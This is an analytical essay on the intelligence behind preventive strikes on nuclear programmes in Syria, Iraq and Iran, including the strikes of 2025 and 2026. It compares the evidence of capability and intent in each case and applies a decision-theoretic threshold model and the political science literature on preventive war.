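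On 9 September the Board ended its 2011 finding against Syria without a vote. Excavation at al-Kibar continues, and at the time of the report the agency was still waiting for the results of samples from two other places, where it had found no nuclear material or equipment.

### The fuel and the deadline

The fuel rods are relevant to a dispute about how soon the reactor could have started. In 2008 American officials could not say where Syria would get fuel, and Riedel later argued that it did not have enough. A reactor of Yongbyon's size takes roughly 50 tonnes of uranium, so the 55 tonnes found in 2026 would have been about enough for a first load. The Americans were right to assume that Syria might start the reactor at any time if it had finished the rods by September 2007, but if it made some of them later, Israel had longer than it thought.

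The discovery also supports Jeffrey Lewis's argument that failing to find the other plants should not have reassured anyone. Syria had a fuel plant, and the American agencies had missed it.

### What is still unknown about a weapons programme

The table compares what American officials knew about each part of a possible weapons programme in April 2008 with what the IAEA had reported by September 2026.

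| Part of a programme | April 2008 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | High confidence | Confirmed, nearly complete |
| Fuel | No source identified | Fuel plant in Syria and 55 tonnes of rods |
| Plutonium separation | No plant found | One site linked to plans for it |
| Weapon design | No evidence | No evidence reported |

The entry on plutonium separation is the most significant new evidence about the reactor's purpose. According to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), the IAEA connected one of the related sites with "planned reprocessing activities". Syria had no civilian need for plutonium, so a plan to separate it makes a military purpose more likely. Such a plan also weakens Riedel's suggestion that the reactor was meant to supply North Korea, because that suggestion relied on Syria having no reprocessing plant.

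It does not rule out that suggestion, because Syria could have separated the plutonium before exporting it. *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026) reports that Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, still sees "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria. He thinks the aim may have been to make plutonium for North Korea, possibly for sale to a third party. American intelligence officials had rejected that idea, and said in 2008 that North Korea had helped for cash.

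Grossi said that the reactor was of a type very efficient at making material for nuclear weapons, but that "intentions cannot be judged". He had earlier gone further, saying that the agency judged some of Syria's activities to be probably related to nuclear weapons. The two statements are compatible if he meant that a weapons purpose was likely but not proven.

Bush would not bomb al-Kibar unless his intelligence agencies said it was part of a weapons programme. Nineteen years later, the IAEA has still not said that it was, even though the government in Damascus is cooperating and inspectors are digging at the site. Documents or witnesses might yet settle whether Syria had a team designing a bomb, but the agency may not look for all the missing evidence. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that Grossi said in September he had no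 instructions to investigate North Korea's part in the project.

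## Iran and the intelligence before the strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 3 December 2007, three months after Israel bombed al-Kibar, the US government published the main judgments of a new National Intelligence Estimate on Iran. In the first of these, American intelligence agencies judged "with high confidence that in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agencies still believed that Iran had not restarted the programme. Israel's intelligence services disagreed, and President Donald Trump said his own agencies were wrong.

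### How Iraq shaped the 2007 estimate

In May 2005, US intelligence agencies were highly confident that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, recounts that a June 2007 draft estimate contained much the same judgment, but then new information arrived. Analysts worried that Iran had planted it, so they checked it and rechecked their old evidence. The finished estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes, and an annex set out other interpretations of the new information.

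The agencies had changed their methods because of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq. The table compares that estimate with the 2007 estimate on Iran, using the published judgments in ODNI's *Iran* (2007) and Treverton's account.

| Iraq, 2002 | Iran, 2007 |
|---|---|
| Used confidence levels without explaining them | Explained the difference between confidence and likelihood |
| Presumed that Iraq was hiding weapons | Did "not assume that Iran intends to acquire nuclear weapons" |
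| Put one important dissent on page 84 | Put disagreements in the main judgments |
| Used a source already labelled a fabricator | Required collecting agencies to assess their own sources |
| Came with a more alarming public paper | Had no separate public version |

Readers could therefore see at once that the Department of Energy was only moderately confident that Iran had halted its whole weapons programme.

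Two of the reforms backfired. New standards required analysts to draw attention to any judgment that had changed, so they put the 2003 halt in the first sentence. The analysts also expected the estimate to stay secret, and wrote it for officials who knew the subject. Bush then decided to publish the main judgments, partly because he expected them to leak. His national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, felt unable to rewrite them for the public because Congress would have compared the two versions and accused the White House of manipulating intelligence again.

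Many readers missed a footnote in which the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret enrichment, excluding the enrichment that Iran had declared. But the declared plants could bring Iran closer to a bomb, because producing fissile material takes longer than designing the weapon. The agencies still thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015, much as they had before. The Washington Institute objected that the halt did "not matter very much" for this reason, and Treverton agrees that the published judgments should have explained the point.

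The estimate nevertheless destroyed the public case for a strike. Bush complained in his memoir that it "tied my hands on the military side", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Warmonger* (2010), an article hostile to him. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, said there was "no possible way" that the United States could now use force alone, according to KPBS (2007). Bush might not have attacked even without the estimate, since he had declined to bomb al-Kibar that July and US forces were already fighting two wars.

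Bush wondered whether the agencies had tried so hard not to repeat their mistake on Iraq that they underestimated Iran. The later record gives his suspicion little support. Treverton reports that intelligence chiefs repeated the main finding until at least early 2012, and that new information tended to confirm it. The agencies attributed the halt to international pressure after Iran's secret work was exposed, and critics had a better case against this explanation. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, suggested that Iran's leaders had become cautious because American troops had just overthrown Saddam Hussein in neighboring Iraq.

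### Three assessments in June 2025

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, told senators that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, according to FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability*.

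On 13 June, the day Israel began bombing, its military said that Iranian scientists were secretly developing every component of a weapon. Israeli officials warned that Iran was nearing a "point of no return". Lillis and Cohen report in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a nuclear weapon* that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the intelligence Israel had shared with Washington "absolutely clear".

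The American and Israeli governments were largely reading the same intelligence. It included reports of Iranian computer modelling, explosives tests and neutron experiments, according to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that relies partly on leaks. By February 2025 both countries had apparently also detected a team of scientists looking for a faster way to build a crude bomb. The Americans wanted more conclusive signs before saying that weapons work had resumed, while Israel preferred early warning, especially after Hamas surprised it in October 2023. The experiments are consistent with a decision to build a bomb, but also with an effort to shorten the work in case Khamenei later made that decision. American analysts had also become less reassuring, dropping in 2024 their usual statement that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for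 a testable device.

The IAEA measured Iran's uranium and reported in May 2025 that the country had about 409 kg enriched to 60%, up from about 275 kg in February, according to Just Security's *Why War?*. Natural uranium contains roughly 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 60% contains less than one. Because nearly all the uranium-238 has already been removed, reaching weapons grade takes little further work. Enriched to 90%, Iran's stock would have yielded at most 273 kg. The IAEA counts 25 kg as enough for a simple bomb, so the stock could have supplied ten bombs, or about nine after allowing for losses.

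The agency also said it had "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared and structured weapons programme. On 12 June its board found Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly for failing to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The finding concerned Iran's cooperation with inspectors and did not establish that Iran was making a bomb.

### From one week to three years

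Officials gave very different answers when asked how close Iran was to a bomb, largely because they were timing different things.

| Who gave the figure | Time | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, May | Probably under a week | Fissile material for one bomb |
| General Michael Kurilla, head of US Central Command, 10 June | About one week, or three weeks | Fissile material for one bomb, or for up to ten |
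| Mossad, as reported by CSIS | 15 days | A crude device |
| Summary for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 21 June | 3 to 8 months | A nuclear device, if nothing went wrong |
| US assessment described by Lillis and Cohen | Up to three years | A weapon that Iran could deliver to a target |

Most of these figures are compatible. Iran could have had the uranium in a week, a device some months later and a working missile warhead long after that. The disagreement was over a crude device, which Mossad thought Iran could build in about two weeks and the Americans thought would take months.

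The White House used the short end of the range of estimates. According to CBS News, its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Iran could make a bomb "within weeks", which "obviously poses an imminent threat". But the American estimate of weeks was for producing fissile material, not a bomb, and a threat is not imminent merely because a state could carry it out quickly. Gabbard, whom Trump had publicly contradicted, now said that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish one, which left open whether it had decided to.

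### Whether the stockpile was enough

Some officials argued that it no longer mattered whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared Iran to a football team that had advanced 99 yards to the one-yard line, and mocked the idea that it did not intend to score. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said it was "irrelevant" whether Khamenei had ordered a bomb, because Iran had everything it needed. Vice President JD Vance said Iran had enriched uranium far beyond any civilian purpose. The IAEA partly supported this argument, since Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons producing uranium enriched to 60%.

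Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, replied that there was no immediate threat, because Iran was not racing to build bombs. In making his comparison, Ratcliffe also assumed that Iran intended to build a bomb, which he needed to prove. A football team advances to the one-yard line only to score, but a government might stop just short of a bomb to deter its enemies or to gain something to trade in negotiations. According to FactCheck.org, American officials had put Iran's breakout time at about one to two weeks since at least July 2024, yet Iran had not built a bomb. The growing stockpile increased the danger, but a short breakout time alone could not explain why June 2025 was the time to attack.

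It is harder to say whether anyone would have noticed a decision to build a weapon in time to stop it. Inspectors still had access to the main enrichment plants, so they had a good chance of detecting a move to 90% there. But Iran had not let them monitor centrifuge production since early 2021, and it could have hidden a small plant. There would have been months to find out and respond if the Americans were right about how long the next step would take, but only about two weeks if Mossad was right. Much of the case for acting on the stockpile alone therefore depended on the shortest estimate of how long a crude device would take to build.

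Israel also had reasons to attack soon that were unrelated to uranium. Its intelligence services expected Iran's arsenal of about 2,500 ballistic missiles to grow to 8,000 within two years, and Iran's allies in the region were unusually weak. These were reasons to attack while it was easier, but not evidence that Iran had begun to build a bomb. An attack could also give Iran a new reason to build one, which worried American officials during the June strikes, according to Lillis and Cohen. Historians argue that the Osirak raid had a similar effect, driving Iraq to start a secret programme.

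### The "imminent threat" of February 2026

American bombers joined the attack on 22 June 2025, hitting the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Trump announced "total obliteration". A leaked Defense Intelligence Agency report concluded, with low confidence, that the strikes had set Iran back by only months. Israeli officials were more optimistic but unsure about the underground halls.

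On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing Khamenei in the first strikes. Trump said that Iran had posed an "imminent threat", and later that it had been weeks from a nuclear bomb, according to an AFP report in Business Recorder. It is hard to see how Iran could have been that close if its enrichment plants had been obliterated eight months earlier, unless it had since rebuilt them or had a working plant that the bombers had missed.

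In written testimony for a Senate hearing on 18 March, Gabbard said there had been "no efforts" since June to rebuild Iran's enrichment capability. The entrances to the bombed underground sites had been buried and sealed with cement, Hall and Schneid (2026) report. She left this passage out at the hearing. She said instead that Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage" to its nuclear infrastructure, according to Jewish Insider (2026).

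Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the committee, accused Gabbard of omitting "the parts that contradict the president" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). She replied that she had been short of time. When Jon Ossoff, another Democrat, questioned her, she confirmed that the written version was the intelligence agencies' assessment (Zeale prints the exchange). She also said that Iran still intended to rebuild, but would not say whether it had been an imminent nuclear threat (Roll Call, 2026).

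Both of her statements could be true if Iran was repairing nuclear buildings other than its enrichment plants. Neither supports the claim that a bomb was weeks away. To produce one that quickly, Iran would have needed working centrifuges as well as its existing uranium. In 2025 CSIS had estimated that Iran could produce material for one bomb in one to three months if it still had its stockpile and could install centrifuges stored elsewhere, but that it would need at least six to twelve months without the more highly enriched uranium. So a fast recovery was possible, but the agencies reported no sign that Iran had attempted one.

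The testimony is limited as evidence. Gabbard submitted it more than two weeks after the war began, so it does not show what Trump's advisers had told him beforehand. Satellites can photograph a sealed tunnel but may miss a small workshop, and no inspectors were at the sites to look for one.

### What inspectors have established since

Inspectors have been able to establish very little because they have had no access to Iran's key nuclear sites since June 2025. In a report of 1 September 2026, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel first attacked. The agency could not say how much remained, in what form or where, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That month Rafael Grossi said that the agency had been blind to the programme for more than a year (The Jerusalem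 Post's *IAEA's Grossi*).

The IAEA's board demanded access and an account of the uranium in June but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). Iran answered in September that it was "irrational" to expect routine inspections during continuous attacks, according to Iranian state media (Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). In October, Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

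Iran's safety concern is reasonable, since both wars included strikes on nuclear facilities. But its refusal prevents anyone from confirming that it has not moved or enriched the uranium. The strikes destroyed much of Iran's known equipment and deprived the outside world of its best measurement of the programme.

### Decisions against the intelligence

In 2003 the American agencies were wrong about Iraq, and political leaders made the agencies' mistaken judgments sound more certain. There is no comparable finding against the agencies over Iran. Without inspectors, no one has independently tested either the American or the Israeli assessment of Iran's intentions in June 2025.

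On 20 June 2025, when a reporter told Trump that his intelligence agencies had no evidence that Iran was building a nuclear weapon, he answered that they were wrong. Vance had argued that "a lot has changed" since Gabbard's testimony in March, but the summary for the Joint Chiefs, dated the day Trump ordered the strikes, still found no decision to build a weapon. Trump had some intelligence to support his view, because Israel had shared its conclusions with him, but he did not explain in public why he preferred Israel's interpretation to that of his own agencies.

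Rubio's position was more consistent. If Iran's capability was enough to justify an attack, he could accept everything the agencies had reported and still support one. The dispute was then about the standard of proof, as it had been between Bush and Olmert over al-Kibar. On this view, better intelligence about Khamenei's intentions would not have changed the decision.

The 2026 war went against the intelligence more clearly. Trump's claim that Iran was weeks from a bomb was about capability. The agencies and the White House had mostly agreed on that capability the year before, but the agencies now saw no effort to restore the most important part of it. Iran's missiles and hostility might have been other reasons for war, but they had no bearing on whether the nuclear claim was true. A senior aide to Gabbard resigned the day before the hearing, saying that there had been no imminent threat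 and that Israel and the media had misled Trump.

The reforms after Iraq were meant to give leaders more careful estimates, and in 2007 one such estimate constrained President Bush. He had been relying on the intelligence agencies to make his case against Iran, so he could hardly dismiss them when they changed their assessment. Trump was willing to contradict the agencies in public. Gabbard first testified almost three months before the June 2025 strikes, but her testimony did not prevent them.

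### The claims of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, with the war unresolved, Trump told Fox News that there was "indication that Iran is looking at gases, looking at bio". He said the United States had shut Iran out of nuclear weapons, and threatened to "wipe them out" if Iran went ahead. According to International Business Times' *Trump Claims Iran Is Developing Biological Weapons* (2026), he offered no evidence or further details. The claim followed Israeli intelligence reports about Iran's ambitions and press reports of an Iranian plan to set off a radioactive "dirty bomb" in Washington, according to *Trump Warns Tehran After ‘Indications of Chemical Weapons’* (Khatib, 2026).

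Iran's foreign ministry replied the next day that the Americans were following "the same fraudulent script" as in 2003. Its spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, recalled Colin Powell holding up a vial at the Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran rejects Donald Trump claims of chemical, biological weapons*. On 25 November the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran belonged to the treaty banning chemical weapons and had been a victim of them in its war with Iraq (DeCamp 2026, *Iran's Araghchi Slams Israel Over Chemical Weapons Claims*).

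The comparison with 2003 is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show that the claim is false. Syria gave a similar answer in 2008 about al-Kibar, where it had been building a reactor. Some analysts believe that Iran has such programmes. Kasra Aarabi of United Against Nuclear Iran, an American pressure group, says they go back more than four decades (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's chemical, biological weapons programs may pose global threat*). If he is right, Trump was wrong to suggest that Iran turned to these weapons because it had lost the nuclear option.

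Trump named no place or substance, so Iran could not disprove his claim, whereas Powell's claims in 2003 were specific enough for inspectors to check. A more precise accusation about chemical weapons would be easier to test, because the treaty banning them lets any member request a short-notice inspection of another. But the treaty's inspectors are short of money, largely because the United States has not paid its share, according to a Reuters report cited in Press TV's *Araghchi* (2026). The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors.

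There was no public deadline for a decision, and Trump said on 19 November that he was "not rushing" and might wait until 2027 to choose his next move. But CBS News' *Trump says next move on Iran may not come until 2027* also cites sources who said the United States and Israel were considering a new assault sooner. Their stated worry was how fast Iran was rebuilding its capacity to produce weapons. On 21 November Trump said he wanted a "permanent" agreement to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Iran was still contesting the accusation on 1 December, when its UN mission called on other countries to make Israel join the treaties against weapons of mass destruction (Press TV's *Iran urges international community to compel Israel to join WMD prohibition treaties* (2026)).

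## How deadlines changed the proof that governments required

Before each of the attacks described so far, someone in government argued that there was no time to wait for better evidence. The table compares the cases, with the two wars on Iran in separate columns.

| | Osirak, 1981 | Iraq, 2003 | Al-Kibar, 2007 | Iran, June 2025 | Iran, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was known | Declared reactor under inspection, no hard evidence of a weapons plan | Past programmes and gaps in the records, no weapons seen | Hidden reactor, no other part of a weapons programme found | Over 400 kg of uranium at 60%, no known order to build a bomb | Stockpile unverified, no sign of renewed enrichment |
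| Shortest time claimed | Plutonium for a bomb after 7 to 8 months of running | A bomb in under a year | Plutonium for a bomb within a year of full operation | Material in a week, a bomb "within weeks" | A bomb in weeks |
| Strike window | Until start-up, in July or September | No known end | Until start-up, possibly within weeks | Narrowing as Iran built missiles | None made public |
| Who set the deadline | The builders of the reactor | Washington | The builders, and the risk of a leak | Mainly Israel | Washington and Israel |
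| Proof required | A dangerous capability in hostile hands | Iraq had to prove it had disarmed | Israel: a secret reactor. United States: a weapons programme | Capability was enough | Never stated |
| What was later found | No organised weapons programme before the raid, a secret one after it | No stockpiles and no active programmes | A nearly complete reactor, weapons purpose likely but unproven | Unresolved, inspectors shut out | Unresolved, inspectors shut out |

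The start-up of the reactors at Osirak and al-Kibar would have ruled out the planned strikes. In the other cases, no single event would have done so, and the attackers had more control over the date.

### Applying the decision rule

Under the rule set out earlier, a government should strike only if the probability *p* that the programme is real is above *F* / (*F* + (1 − *q*)*M*). Here *F* is the harm from striking an innocent target, *M* is the harm from missing a real programme, and *q* is the chance that waiting settles the question in time.

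In 1981 and 2007, *q* was low for anyone set on an air strike, because the best evidence of the reactor's purpose would have come only after it started running. Israel learned a little more by waiting in 2007. Riedel reports in The National Interest that Israeli commandos flew to the al-Kibar area that August and collected soil and plant samples. But these could only help show that the building was a reactor, which American and Israeli officials already accepted. Governments willing to use other means had more time. For example, France could have stopped supplying fuel to Osirak, and Bush could have given Syria an ultimatum.

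In March 2003 inspectors were working in Iraq, and Hans Blix expected to resolve the main remaining issues within months. American officials nevertheless acted as if they would learn nothing by waiting. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose again that *F* = 1 and *M* = 3, and that a government is 60% sure the programme is real. Striking at once then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 whatever *q* is, while the expected loss from waiting depends heavily on *q*.

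| Chance that waiting settles the question | How sure the government must be to strike | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 0.18 |
| 70% | 53% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.90 |
| 0% | 25% | 1.80 |

If the true chance, *q*, is 90% but officials believe it is zero, their threshold for striking falls from 77% to 25% certainty. At 60% certainty, they will expect striking to do less than a quarter as much harm as waiting, when the expected harm is really more than twice as great. Waiting is the better choice at that level of certainty whenever *q* is above about 78%.

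For Iraq, *q* should have been much higher for the nuclear programme than for the old anthrax, and it depended on American troops staying in the Gulf. These are good reasons to put *q* below 90%, but they don't justify setting it to zero. An invasion also does far more harm than an air raid. If *F* is as large as *M*, the threshold is 91% when *q* is 90%, and 50% even when there is nothing more to learn.

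### How the standard fell

Officials who felt short of time tended to accept evidence that a state could build a weapon in place of evidence that it had one. Evidence of capability, such as photographs of a building or kilograms of uranium, usually comes early, while evidence of a decision to build a bomb comes late or never. Begin and Olmert relied on evidence of capability, as did Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, in 2025. But a state that could build a bomb may choose not to. Suppose that one in three states in Iran's position would go on to build one. Even perfect evidence of capability would then justify only a 33% probability that Iran would do so. That is enough for a strike if waiting would reveal nothing, but not if waiting had a 50% chance of showing whether Iran would build a bomb.

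The burden of proof also shifted to the suspected state. Iraq had sixteen weeks to prove its innocence, though South Africa had needed two years even with full cooperation. In a blog post about their theory, Debs and Monteiro write that the United States demanded "incontrovertible evidence" that Iraq had disarmed and could not obtain it. This demand made waiting seem less useful than it was, because inspectors could learn a good deal about current weapons work without proving complete innocence.

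Finally, officials gave the worst-case date instead of the likely one. In 2002, Bush said Iraq could have a nuclear weapon in less than a year, but that date depended on Iraq getting uranium or plutonium from abroad. In 2025, the White House said Iran was weeks from a bomb. It is sensible to plan for an early date, since acting too late may be disastrous, but the risk of waiting also depends on how likely that date is. If there was a 10% chance that Iraq would obtain foreign uranium within a year, waiting a year carried at most a 10% risk of a bomb made that way. Someone who heard only "less than a year" would probably have assumed a much greater risk.

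### Whether the deadline came first

All this happened when officials believed time was short, but that does not prove the deadline was the cause. Leaders who have already decided to attack on weak evidence have a reason to stress how little time is left.

The order of events in Iraq supports this suspicion. In September 2002, the Bush administration published its case for acting despite uncertainty, six months before the deadline it later set for Iraq. Begin got his cabinet's approval for the Osirak raid in October 1980, at least eight months before the reactor was due to start. The coming deadline may have influenced him, since he knew the reactor would start eventually, but he was not reacting to a last-minute emergency.

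A government could also lower its standard of proof without a deadline. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They had not announced any date after which a strike would become impossible, and American agencies had seen no effort to rebuild the enrichment plants.

### One reactor, two decisions

Al-Kibar is the best test of whether deadlines changed the proof that governments required, because Bush and Olmert had the same photographs and expected the reactor to start at about the same time. The deadline therefore cannot explain why Olmert attacked and Bush refused.

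They differed in the proof they required and in the harm they expected from being wrong. In his memoir, quoted by Fuhrmann, Bush wrote that destroying the reactor with American aircraft would be "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback".

The comparison is imperfect because the two decisions were not independent. Bush knew that Israel was ready to act alone, so he could refuse to attack and still expect the reactor to be destroyed. If Israel had been unable to reach al-Kibar, he might have accepted weaker proof.

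An older case avoids this problem. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of work by the political scientist Rachel Whitlark, President Kennedy was deeply pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons and considered several military options against China's programme. Fuhrmann lists tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs among these options. Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy in November 1963, was more optimistic and much less interested in attacking. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, so American interest in a strike fell as the deadline approached.

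In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark concludes that what leaders believed about nuclear weapons and deterrence before taking office explains when they choose preventive force. Whitlark applies this to eight American and Israeli leaders, including Begin, Olmert and George W. Bush. The account is convincing for Kennedy and Johnson but less so for Bush, because fixed beliefs cannot explain why he invaded Iraq in 2003 but declined to bomb Syria four years later.

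### Rival explanations

Fear after the attacks of 11 September 2001 explains part of the American change. Debs and Monteiro argue that the attacks destroyed the administration's trust that its agencies could detect threats in time, and made officials more sensitive to unlikely disasters. In terms of the decision rule, officials raised *M* and lowered their estimate of *q*. This explains why Washington tolerated uncertainty about Iraq in 1999 and 2000 but not in 2003, even though Iraq's own timetable had become no more urgent. But fear of terrorism did not affect Israel's decision in 1981 or persuade Bush to attack Syria.

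Debs and Monteiro regard the invasion as a rational response to uncertainty. They say the inspections produced ambiguous results, which is fair for chemical and biological weapons. But they also say the main motive for the war was to stop Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon, and the inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The political scientist David Lake, who debated them on the blog Duck of Minerva, instead blames cognitive bias and self-delusion. His explanation fits the last weeks before the war better, because a government weighing the evidence should have become less certain after the report of 7 March.

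Hostility to the regime helps explain which countries become targets. Fuhrmann points out that every state attacked over its nuclear programme while it had no nuclear weapons was undemocratic, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also built or considered building the bomb. But Saddam was as much a dictator in 1999 as in 2003, when the United States invaded, and both Washington and Jerusalem saw Assad as a dictator, though only Israel attacked his reactor. The nature of the regime therefore does little to explain when a government attacks or how much proof it requires.

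Expected retaliation is a stronger rival to the deadline explanation. Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States attacked Iraq rather than North Korea, whose weapons programme was real, because North Korea could have inflicted terrible damage on South Korea with conventional weapons. Israel similarly chose not to attack Syria's chemical weapons plants, though the weapons existed and proof was not the obstacle. Riedel recounts that a British newspaper reported in January 1988 that Israel was considering an attack. He thinks Israel probably held back because Syria already had enough plants and armed missiles to survive a raid and hit Tel Aviv.

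In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) argues that some wars happen because both sides expect continued peace to cost them more than fighting would, and that the cost of arming explains the Iraq War. If so, Washington was partly trying to end the expense of containing Saddam, and better evidence about his weapons would have mattered less.

Domestic politics is the hardest influence to isolate, because the political and technical deadlines often coincided. Begin and Olmert were both at risk of losing office, so they would have had reasons to act soon even if the reactors had been delayed.

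The expected downsides of a strike seem to explain more of these decisions than deadlines do, including Israel's decision not to strike in 1988 and Bush's in 2007. But officials cannot infer a building's purpose or a government's intentions from those downsides. Deadlines probably had more influence on how leaders justified acting on incomplete evidence and, at Osirak and al-Kibar, on when they attacked.

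### What happens across many cases

Statistical studies can include the many programmes that nobody attacked. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers attacks on nuclear facilities from 1941 to 2000, including wartime attacks, and occasions when leaders seriously considered attacking. Serious consideration included approving a strike that never happened, asking another country to help with a strike, or a minister privately advocating one.

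Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or plan to attack, when the two states had fought each other before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two governments' foreign policy interests diverged. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict very probably matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Other researchers got the same result in 2020 when they reran the original data and code, though this doesn't test whether the original cases were well chosen.

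In a 2009 version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers in general. This seems to conflict with the evidence about expected consequences, but it may mean only that they had no consistent effect across the whole dataset. They clearly mattered in some cases. Fuhrmann cites fear of condemnation as one reason India did not bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s.

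In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps applied the theory to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They judged an attack less likely than news coverage implied, largely because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran's facilities were dispersed and some might be secret. No attack came until June 2025. By then, one of the conditions behind the forecast no longer held, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024.

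The strongest statistical evidence for the influence of deadlines comes from political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, they examined 219 cases and compared programmes that intelligence agencies thought were less than four years from success with those that seemed further away.

| Estimated time to success | Chance of a preventive attack |
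|---|---|
| Less than four years | About 6% |
| More than four years | 1.9% |

Governments were therefore about three times as likely to attack when a bomb seemed near, and more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider attacking. A short deadline seems to lead governments to consider an attack much more reliably than it leads them to carry one out. These percentages imply at most thirteen attacks, so reclassifying one or two would change them noticeably. Officials who favour an attack may also encourage shorter estimates, in which case the estimate partly results from the wish to strike.

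In a comparison of many countries, Sobek, Foster and Robison likewise found that the path to a bomb is often violent. The two lines of research are compatible. Past wars help explain why Israel feared Iraq more than Algeria, which may also have wanted a bomb. The reactor's schedule can explain why Israel attacked in June 1981, which an enmity dating from 1948 cannot.

### A model of waiting and suspicion

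Bas and Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modelled how long a government will wait before attacking a state it suspects of seeking a bomb. In the model, the suspect state must complete two stages to get a bomb, and a rival occasionally receives a report showing which stage it has reached. The rival attacks if the report shows the second stage. If the report shows the first, the rival becomes less suspicious and its wait starts over. When no report arrives, the rival grows more suspicious, and after long enough it may attack without any new evidence.

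Suppose the suspect has a 20% chance of completing each stage in any year. After one year without a report, the rival should put the probability that the suspect is in the second stage at 17%. Even if the rival still sees nothing, that probability should rise to 50% after five years and 67% after ten.

Better monitoring generally makes the rival wait longer and reduces mistaken wars, because it is more likely to produce a useful report. A much faster weapons programme generally has the opposite effect. Both results fit the role of *q* in the decision rule. However, better monitoring does not always prevent a bomb. Each report that a programme is still at an early stage gives the suspect more time, which in some conditions makes the suspect more likely to succeed in building one.

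An important limitation of the model as a guide to Iraq is that the suspected state always pursues a bomb unless the two states make a deal. A "mistaken" war in the model is therefore one against a real programme that is less advanced than the attacker feared, whereas Iraq had no active nuclear programme in 2003. Years without evidence of a programme are much weaker grounds for suspicion if the state might have given up. The model also sets the deadline at the completion of a bomb and leaves out the closing of the window for a strike, which mattered most at Osirak and al-Kibar.

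### The preventive war paradox

A deadline focuses leaders on whether an attack can still succeed, and can distract them from its consequences. Scott Silverstone, who teaches at the US Military Academy, argues that a preventive attack can achieve its military aim and still leave the attacker less secure. In *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (2016), he says the usual logic of preventive war rests on "stunted strategic grounds". The Modern War Institute applies the idea to Osirak, where the raid damaged Israel's standing abroad and prompted Iraq's secret programme.

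This possibility raises the proof a government should require. Suppose that striking a state without a weapons programme has a 30% chance of provoking it to start one, and that the new programme would do the full harm *M*. With *F* = 1 and *M* = 3, the expected harm from a mistaken strike rises from 1 to 1.9. The threshold rises from 77% to 86% when *q* is 90%, and from 25% to 39% when *q* is zero.

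The paradox does not always hold. Syria did not rebuild al-Kibar, though its government soon faced a civil war. Braut-Hegghammer suggests in a brief for the Belfer Center that the effect depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A state with few facilities may find it too expensive to start again, while one that has mastered the whole process of making fissile material can rebuild and may hurry to get a bomb. If that is right, the danger is greatest with a country like Iran, and it was in Iran's case that officials most emphasized short breakout times.

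### What so few cases can show

Five attacks are too few to separate the effects of a deadline, the drawbacks of striking, the leader's beliefs and the target's hostility. The attacks are also not independent of one another, because Israel took part in four of them, the Osirak raid produced the doctrine behind the al-Kibar strike, and the failure in Iraq helped to restrain Bush in 2007.

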